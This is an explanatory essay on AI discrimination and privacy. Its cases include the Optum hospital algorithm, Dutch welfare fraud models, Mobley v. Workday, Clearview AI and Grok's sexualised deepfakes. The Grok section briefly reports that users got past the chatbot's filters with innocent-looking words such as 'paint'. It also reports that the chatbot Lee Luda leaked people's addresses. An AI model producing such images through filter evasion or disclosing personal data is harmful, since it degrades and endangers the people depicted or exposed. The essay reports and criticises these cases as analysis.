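Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their group. In 2022, the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000. A fixed rule like this requires no AI. The Dutch benefits department also discriminated directly when it used nationality in its risk model.

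Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. American lawyers call this disparate impact. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article on the website of the University of Miami's law review, explains how such a case proceeds. The applicant must identify a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well without the same effect.

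Deleting race and sex from a program's inputs prevents the most obvious kind of direct discrimination, but it does little against the indirect kind.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied one such program using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for extra help and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

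The program did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A test of whether the score meant the same thing for both groups, like the one COMPAS passed, would have shown almost no problem.

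But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

The program missed this difference because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an average of $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. All the patients had insurance, but poorer ones may have found it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may also have contributed. In one experiment, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned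 to white doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem in two ways that are easy to confuse. They first simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. News reports often quote these figures, but the simulation used illnesses patients turned out to have, which no program can know in advance.

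The other estimate came from an experiment in which the researchers trained three new programs on the same patients, with the same inputs and method, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the roughly 3 percent of patients each program scored highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
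| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Only the target differed between the programs, so the target must explain the change. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused the bias. The data stayed the same, which counts against the common alternative explanation that it included too few Black patients.

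The program's maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The number of diagnosed illnesses isn't a perfect measure of need either, because people who see a doctor less often will have fewer diagnoses. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the real gap was larger than the reported one.

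Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies the maker as Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group. Optum called the conclusions misleading because it intended hospitals to combine the score with other information, above all doctors' judgment. That defense depends on doctors correcting the scores, and Obermeyer and colleagues found little correction. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random from among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients whom the new program expected to be sickest at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

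Developers may overlook this kind of mistake because they are used to looking for faults in the data. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 blog posts, reports and similar texts, which often attribute unfairness to unrepresentative data, model design, human judgment and poor evaluation. A team working from that list could easily have collected more records of Black patients but still trained the system to predict cost.

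### Inputs that stand in for a group

Until 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients on their risk of fraud. Its inputs included people's command of Dutch and social workers' impressions of them. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that people who spoke little Dutch were at a disadvantage, and that seeming shy to a social worker could raise a person's score. Poor Dutch is a fairly reliable sign that someone grew up abroad, so the model could disadvantage immigrants even if the city never entered anyone's ethnicity.

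Such inputs are hard to judge because they may also contain relevant information. Someone who struggles with Dutch may be more likely to make a mistake on a form. That could justify offering help, but it is a poor reason to suspect fraud.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input can make a program's predictions worse, although developers often assume it can only improve them. This can happen when the program suffers from label bias, meaning that its target measures the real outcome with systematic errors. Arrests are such a target when the real concern is crime, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

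Suppose Ann lives where police catch one offence in two, and Bea lives where they catch one in ten. Each has two past arrests, so Ann has probably committed about four offences and Bea about twenty. Suppose also that the average person in their court records committed eight offences, and that each person's later offending tends to move halfway towards that average. Ann will then commit about six more offences and be arrested three times, while Bea will commit about fourteen and be arrested once or twice.

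A program given only arrest records gives Ann and Bea the same score. If it also uses their neighbourhoods, it will predict arrests better, but it will rank Ann as the greater risk even though Bea will commit more than twice as many crimes. In a city where police concentrate on Black neighbourhoods, Ann is also more likely than Bea to be Black.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude from this that developers should leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more of what the program predicts but less of what the developers care about, or the reverse. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the real outcome, so the researchers had to simulate who would reoffend when they tested it on 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in an American county.

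### Amazon's résumé tool

In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. A team had started work in 2014 and trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The program learned to favor men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the program neutral towards these terms, but could not be sure that it wouldn't sort applicants by sex in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

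It is unclear whether Amazon's recruiting program ever affected anyone. Five people familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters looked at the program's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. If Amazon is right, the program was a failed prototype that was never deployed, and the company found the problem before it harmed applicants. Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless introduce it as a well-known example of AI's harmful consequences.

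The case still helps explain how past decisions can mislead a program. If managers preferred men, a program that agrees with them more often will look more accurate. Collecting more of the same records would not help, because they all contain the same preference.

### Mobley v. Workday

A major pending lawsuit about AI in hiring is against Workday, an American company that supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

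One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and can pick up an employer's existing preferences. Workday denies this, saying in a statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology considers only qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

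The court has not yet decided who is right, only which claims may proceed and who may join them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of the employers, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. If developers could not be treated as agents, they could leave all the legal risk to their customers. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined.

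On 22 June 2026, Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with plaintiff Jill Hughes's claim about proxies for disability. Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that look like treatment and recovery, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in the latest ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that allows job applicants to claim indirect age discrimination under federal law.

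The plaintiffs have also asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

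The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually received many rejections, so their experiences will look alike whether or not the software discriminates. For the same reason, Mobley's 100 rejections are poor evidence against Workday. Deciding whether the software discriminates would require the scores, ages and qualifications of many applicants. The lack of age data hurts the plaintiffs' case, but it also prevents the available data from showing that the software doesn't discriminate.

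Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Testing language models with invented applicants

Researchers who can't see an employer's records can test a model for bias by giving it nearly identical résumés under different names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that measure how closely texts match. They combined 554 résumés with 120 first names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. They then compared these résumés with 571 job descriptions, for a total of more than three million pairings. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of the tests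 and women's names in 11.1 percent.

A larger experiment in 2025 found a different pattern. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. At a given cutoff, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

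Random assignment makes these results good evidence that a name itself changed the score. But the two experiments produced different results for women, so a finding about one model may not apply to another. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments with newer ones, and a company's product may add its own instructions or hide names. An employer would have to repeat the test on the system it uses.

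### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare benefits scandal and wanted to avoid repeating it. The city developed Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 inputs and was trained on historical data about which applications had required further investigation. The inputs excluded sensitive characteristics such as nationality, and the city used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using the model on real applicants.

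The first version of Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city reweighted the training data, and test results improved. But in a 2023 pilot on live applications, the disparity reversed. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model now unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund says the bias against women "remained", so the accounts differ on whether it was new. The city judged the system neither fair nor effective and scrapped it.

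Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later investigated what had gone wrong. Few governments have been as open about a failure as the city, which, according to the Pulitzer Center, gave them several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants.

**The data.** Smart Check learned from past investigations, so it could learn whom caseworkers had tended to suspect as well as who had made a wrongful claim. Reweighting is meant to remove such patterns, but it can introduce others. Suppose the old records cover 50 migrants and 50 other applicants, and caseworkers marked 30 of the migrants and 10 of the others as needing investigation. A common method gives each case this weight:

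weight = (group's share of all cases × result's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

Each marked migrant then counts as (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.3, or about two-thirds of a case, and each of the other marked applicants counts as (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1, or two cases. Both groups now have the equivalent of 20 marked cases. But the model now relies heavily on the ten marked applicants who aren't migrants. If eight of them happen to be women, the model may learn to flag applicants who resemble those women. Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, though the reversal alone doesn't prove it.

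The city could measure fairness by age, sex, nationality and country of birth, and in several ways for each. Fixing one difference can create another, and a system can't meet every definition of fairness at once when groups differ in how often they need investigation. A short pilot produces few wrongful flags per group, so differences between groups can appear or disappear by chance.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, opposed the project. Its objection would have applied even if the model's mistakes had fallen evenly on everyone, because an investigation burdens people who have done nothing wrong and badly need the money.

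The most likely technical causes are the training data and the attempted correction, since a model can learn only from the data it is given and the direction of the bias changed after the reweighting. Outsiders could test this by retraining the model with different weights. The hospital experiment would be harder to repeat because it worked only when researchers had a better target. Doctors can measure blood pressure, but no similar measurement shows whether an application is honest.

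### Banning risk profiling or improving it

Amnesty International wants governments to ban AI risk-profiling systems. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that Amnesty considers them discriminatory and says they can produce misleading results that violate international human rights law. The EU's AI Act instead classes many systems that help decide on public benefits as high-risk, which brings additional duties rather than a ban.

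One argument for a ban is that serious fraud is rare, so even with a good model, most of the people flagged will be innocent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent. A model that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will flag 160 fraudulent applications and 980 honest ones. If past investigations concentrated on migrants, the honest people flagged may mostly be migrants too, and the records that would reveal this come from the same investigations. Welfare applicants also can't switch to another provider. Amsterdam's failure with Smart Check strengthens the case for a ban, because the city took most of the precautions that experts recommend.

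Those who favor improving these systems can reply that a city has to choose somehow whom to investigate. Caseworkers have prejudices too, and these are much harder to test for, because nobody can have a caseworker judge the same application a thousand times with a different name. Amsterdam found Smart Check's disparities during a pilot and stopped, whereas a biased office can carry on for decades without anyone measuring the bias. The hospital program also shows that developers can remove most of a bias once they know its source.

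Choosing applications at random would be fair to every group, but it would find less fraud. In the example above, 1,140 random checks would uncover about 23 fraudulent applications, compared with the model's 160. A city might reasonably accept that loss, or check everyone's income against tax records instead of predicting who is dishonest.

The argument for a ban is strongest where being flagged burdens people and nobody has an independent measure of what the model is supposed to predict. Welfare fraud profiling usually meets both conditions. The hospital program met neither, since a high score brought extra care and researchers could check patients' health. A city that still wants to profile applicants could first investigate a few thousand chosen at random. Those results would not depend on whom caseworkers had suspected before, so the city could use them to test a model and to find out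 whether its staff had been any fairer than the model.

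## Privacy: when personal data or likenesses are used without permission

Rotterdam's fraud model scored welfare recipients partly on whether they had seemed shy to a social worker. People could object on privacy grounds that they had met the social worker to get help, not to supply evidence against themselves. They could make this objection even if the model made no mistakes and shyness predicted fraud equally well for everyone.

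### Three accounts of privacy

Suppose a runner buys a watch that records her heart rate, and she agrees to forty pages of terms without reading them. The terms let the maker sell her readings, and it sells them to a life insurer, which raises her premium.

One account treats privacy as control over information. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, described it in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, the sale wronged the runner only if tapping "agree" wasn't real consent. The account explains why permission matters, but it makes privacy easy to sign away. It is also too broad, because people have no veto over many legitimate uses of information about them, such as a tax office learning their salary.

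The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this test, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. Describing a flow requires specifying the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it passes (in confidence, for example, or for money). People who buy a sports watch expect their heart readings to go to the maker and perhaps a coach, so selling the readings to an insurer breaks the norm even if the user agreement permits it.

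A new flow of information can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. A hospital that starts sending allergy records to ambulance crews would probably meet this test. The account is harder to apply where norms aren't settled. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor, a friend or nobody, and it isn't obvious which of these cases should set the norms for chatbots.

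*A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, lists sixteen activities that can wrong people instead of looking for a single essence of privacy. It groups them under collecting information, processing it, spreading it and invading people's lives. Selling the runner's readings is "secondary use", meaning use for a purpose other than the original one. The list is convenient for classifying cases, but it doesn't explain why these activities belong together or whether a new practice should be added.

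On all three accounts, privacy is different from data security, which means keeping data away from people who have no authority to see it. The runner's complaint is just as strong if the watchmaker sends the readings to the insurer over a perfectly encrypted connection. The theft of a bakery's recipes is a security failure but doesn't violate anyone's privacy, because the recipes aren't about anyone. The two overlap when an organisation looks after personal data carelessly.

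### A study of 321 incidents

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses Solove's list to study how AI changes privacy risks. The researchers took their cases from AIAAIC, which held 1,049 in August 2023. Of these, 364 were labelled "privacy issues". The researchers removed those that involved no AI or no privacy risk to users, which left 310. They also read 69 randomly chosen cases without the label and found privacy risks in 11, for a total of 321.

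If those 11 cases reflect the rate across all 685 unlabelled cases, about 110 of the 685 involve privacy. Counting only the cases that the repository labels as privacy would then miss roughly a quarter of the privacy cases.

The researchers merged some of Solove's categories, dropped those that matched no incidents and added physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading people's character from their looks. They counted AI as creating a risk if its capabilities or requirements made the risk possible, and as worsening a risk if it increased its scale, frequency or intensity.

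| Risk | Meaning | Incidents | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Disturbing people's solitude in physical space | 160 | Worsened |
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording people | 150 | Worsened |
| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of how their data is used, or no say in it | 149 | Worsened |
| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | 124 | Created new forms |
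| Aggregation | Combining data to infer more than it states | 49 | Created new forms |
| Disclosure | Revealing or improperly sharing personal data | 45 | Both |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | 39 | Worsened |
| Physiognomy | Inferring personality or feelings from looks or voice | 27 | Created |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive data easier for more people to reach | 23 | Worsened |
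| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about people | 20 | Created new forms |
| Exposure | Revealing intimate things that people normally conceal | 17 | Created new forms |
| Insecurity | Protecting personal data carelessly | 17 | Worsened |

AI created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 93 percent. An incident counts if AI changed at least one of its risks, and the share is much lower for some individual risks. AI made no real difference in 76 of the 149 cases of exclusion or in 12 of the 17 cases of insecurity. Companies were collecting data secretly and leaving it unprotected before they used AI.

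The cases came from a collection of AI controversies, so the 93 percent also isn't the share of all privacy breaches in which AI matters. It depends on a judgment about what would have happened without AI. For example, South Korea's justice ministry tried to build a system for screening travellers using photos of over 100 million foreigners. Lee and colleagues count this as AI worsening surveillance, because without software to sort the photos there would be little reason to collect so many. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. When the two coders labelled 65 cases separately, they agreed very closely on which risks were present (the average kappa was 0.94). But they settled the role of AI by discussing each case, so there is no agreement score for the 93 percent.

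### Reuse: the Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began giving DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when blood tests suggest a sudden kidney injury, but most of the patients had no kidney problem. The records went back five years and included HIV diagnoses, overdoses and abortions.

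The Royal Free argued that it was sharing the records for patients' direct care, for which British hospitals can rely on implied consent. This is a good argument for sharing the records of a patient whose kidneys are failing on a ward that uses Streams, but DeepMind first used the records to test the app, before any doctor relied on it. In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law. The hospitals had not told patients enough, and the ICO was not persuaded that the tests required 1.6 million people's records. The ICO did not fine the Royal Free, which promised to change its procedures.

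On the control account, the wrong is that patients had no real chance to refuse. Contextual integrity makes the case harder to judge, because hospitals routinely pass records to laboratories and software suppliers. The purpose was unusual, and perhaps so was the recipient's ownership by an advertising company. Lee and colleagues list the case under disclosure and describe the aim as developing a model for detecting kidney injury. But Streams applied a formula that the health service already used, and DeepMind did not train a model on the records, so the case, like Robodebt, is weak evidence about machine learning.

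A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. In December 2024, the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim proceed because it had to rely on facts true of all 1.6 million people, and some of their records contained almost nothing private. The ruling concerned the form of the lawsuit and didn't overturn the ICO's finding.

Reusing personal data can be justified, since hospitals need old records for research and developers may need sensitive data to test a system for bias. It is hardest to defend when the people the data describes never dealt with the organisation. In November 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the social network X to stop training AI models on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered while working for users. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according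 to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relies on a POLITICO report.

### Collection without consent: Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from social media and other websites so that police could identify a stranger by uploading a picture. The company has defended itself by pointing out that the photos were public.

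That defence has some force if privacy means control, because people who post a photo publicly have given up much of their control over who sees it. It is much weaker if privacy means contextual integrity. Someone who posts wedding pictures expects guests and the occasional curious stranger to look at them, and doesn't expect to add every guest, including those who posted nothing themselves, to a permanent database of faces that police can search.

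In May 2022, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal cancelled both in October 2023, and the litigation has continued. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal thought data protection law could reach an American company that watches people in Britain. But it held that Clearview's activities fell outside the law's subject matter because its customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the law did not extend to what foreign states do.

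The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025 and held that the ICO did have jurisdiction. It returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). In December 2025, the Upper Tribunal allowed Clearview to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Three and a half years after the fine, the courts had ruled only on whether the ICO had the power to impose it.

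Other European regulators imposed larger fines on Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview lost its right to appeal the Dutch decision because it did not object in time. It maintains that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the fine is unenforceable. A regulator can do little to collect from a company with no assets in its territory.

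### Exposed conversations

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had pressed a button to share a conversation, typically with one other person. The button created a web page that search engines could find, with no warning to users. Some of the conversations contained medical and psychological questions.

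Grok's share button worked as xAI had built it, and the conversations reached Google without a break-in. A few weeks earlier, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations had also appeared in Google search results, although OpenAI had asked users to tick a box before making a conversation discoverable. OpenAI then removed the option because people were sharing things by accident. If privacy is strictly a matter of controlling one's own information, only the ChatGPT users had agreed to the exposure. But someone who sends a friend a link to a conversation about panic attacks expects only the friend to read it, and a small tick box does little to change that expectation.

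Weak security can expose the same kind of conversation. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database on the public internet without a password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone else had found it first.

A chatbot can also leak personal information from its training data. Lee and colleagues describe how Lee Luda, a chatbot trained on real text conversations, revealed people's names, nicknames and home addresses. The information came out in the chatbot's ordinary answers, so a password on the database would not have prevented the leak.

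### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The best-known European case about a chatbot began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions, including a public information campaign.

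In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists five charges. One was that OpenAI had failed to report the leak to the Garante. The other four, which did not concern the leak, were that OpenAI had failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had explained its data use inadequately, had no system for checking users' ages, and had never run the earlier campaign.

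The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority. Under EU law, a company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country when its data processing affects people in several countries. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of its charges.

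The Garante replied that it had kept only the violations that were already complete by then, and had passed the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It held that the case belongs to whichever authority is competent at the time of the final decision, since otherwise a court would have to work out the nature of each violation before it knew who could judge it. The rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company take a case away from a regulator by opening an office in another country before the investigation ends.

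The court did not rule on any of the five charges, so they remain allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits a €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, but there have been very few fines.

### Grok's sexualised images

From spring 2025, anyone on X could tag Grok's account under a post and ask it to alter the picture. An upgrade in July made Grok better at keeping people's faces recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Within days, users were getting Grok to undress people in these pictures, partly by using innocent-looking words such as "paint" to get past its filters.

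The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January 2026, more than 23,000 of them of children. The commissioner accepted that such images existed but took no position on the number. Computer Weekly reported that another group, AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of the images it sampled, and that 81 percent of those images showed people who appeared to be women.

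xAI and X said they began investigating on 28 December. They blocked such requests to Grok's account on X on 8 January and extended the block to the separate Grok app on 14 January. X later told the commissioner that its measures had cut violations by about half, without giving the number it had started from.

In June 2026, the commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. The commissioner concluded that they had not obtained consent from the people shown, and that no reasonable person would consider it appropriate to offer a tool that could make sexualised deepfakes without effective safeguards. The companies argued that users decided what to generate, for personal or artistic purposes. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Before the scandal, xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks and rated the occasional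 sexualised deepfake a "low" risk.

The companies rejected the findings and refused to suspend the image generator, though they agreed to outside audits. The commissioner could not force them to do more because current Canadian law gives the office no power to issue orders (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, news release, 2026).

Several other proceedings have not reached a decision. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed its risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Jess Asato, a British MP, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop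 Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's allegation that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The companies blame "bad actors" and say they acted promptly.

### What is wrong with a fake picture?

It may seem odd to call a fake nude a breach of privacy, since the image reveals nothing true about the person's body. A breach of privacy usually involves someone finding something out.

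The case for calling these images a privacy violation rests on the photos used to make them. Grok used a photo of a real person and kept the face. People post holiday photos to show friends where they have been, so feeding one into a program that digitally undresses people breaks the norms under which it was shared, regardless of the resulting image. The Canadian commissioner also held that a picture of an identifiable person is information about that person even if what it shows is false. The same applies to the false note in Rebecca Green's medical record. This account also explains why making the picture is wrong even before anyone shares it.

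A user who asks Grok to turn a photo of someone into a sexual picture sends that photo to the company without the person's permission, and so does a user who asks it to add a silly hat. Almost nobody would consider the two comparable, so the missing permission can't be what makes the sexual picture so much worse.

Solove's list doesn't fully settle how to classify deepfake pornography. Lee and colleagues place it under exposure, which they define as revealing something, though a fake reveals nothing. Distortion fits better when viewers might believe the picture is real. On X, however, the request to undress someone often appeared in the same thread as the result, so anyone could see that the picture was fake.

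Dignity explains the difference between the fake nude and the hat. A man who posts a fake nude under a woman's own photo uses her body for his amusement and shows everyone, including her, that her refusal doesn't count. This degrades her even if nobody believes the image is real and she loses nothing she could claim for in court. Dignity also helps explain why most of the targets were women, which would be a coincidence if the only wrong were a breach of data protection.

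Dignity is a hard value to apply because political cartoons also degrade people, and often should be allowed to. The philosopher Carl Öhman raised a sharper difficulty in *Introducing the pervert's dilemma* (2020). Most people think it is permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone but wrong to make a deepfake of them. Yet if the maker never shows the deepfake to anyone, it is hard to say how it differs from the fantasy. Öhman answers that deepfake pornography has to be judged as a social practice, one that overwhelmingly degrades women. His argument is convincing when applied to X in January 2026, but less so when applied to a single picture that one person makes and deletes.

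The argument based on harm is the most practical. The commissioner lists damage to reputation, psychological damage, lost jobs, cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and adds that offenders can use such pictures to groom children. A fake can cause most of these harms just as effectively as a real photo. An employer who finds one may not check where it came from, and a teenager whose classmates pass one around gets little comfort from knowing that it is false. Regulators can also use harm to rank cases by urgency, with pictures of children first.

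It is hard to explain in terms of harm why it is wrong to make a picture of someone without permission if the picture never leaves its maker's laptop. The risk of a leak could count as harm, but that risk is close to zero if the file is deleted after a minute, and many people would still feel wronged if they learned of it. Their distress doesn't settle whether they were wronged, because it depends on their believing that they were, and an account of the wrong has to establish whether that belief is correct.

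Dignity best accounts for both the hat and the laptop, so it is the most plausible explanation of what is distinctively wrong with these pictures. It is also the hardest to write into a rule, and it isn't one of the four values. Of those four, the Grok images violated privacy and nonmaleficence, because xAI used people's photos without permission and exposed those people to serious harm.

The authorities' powers differ in a similar way. Canadian privacy law covers the making of a picture. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, enforces the duties of platforms such as X to protect people from illegal content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom therefore can't investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that its inquiry into X was still open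 in mid-October, without a finding. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones.

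## Transparency: when people cannot learn how they were judged

Many of the people whose photos Grok edited to undress them could see the results in the replies under the originals. People who fail a program's assessment often see only a refusal or a visit from an investigator, and may never learn that a program was involved.

Suppose a housing association uses a program to rank applicants for its flats, and a bus driver with two children comes 412th. The driver may not know that a program did the ranking. Even if they do, they may not know how it works, for instance that it awards points for children, high rent and years on the waiting list. If they have read the full list of points, they may still not know that they came 412th because a clerk entered "0" under children. And if they find the mistake, they may have no way to make the association correct it.

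An organisation can provide some of these things without the others. An association that publishes its points system but never shows applicants their own records has explained how the system works but not how it reached their results. One that sends every applicant a personal explanation but ignores all replies has given reasons but no way to contest them. Transparency, as defined here, covers whether people can learn that a system was used, how it works and why it reached its result. People want this information partly so they can contest the result, but coders should record the lack of a way to do so separately, because a completely open process can still allow no appeal.

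### Three sources of opacity

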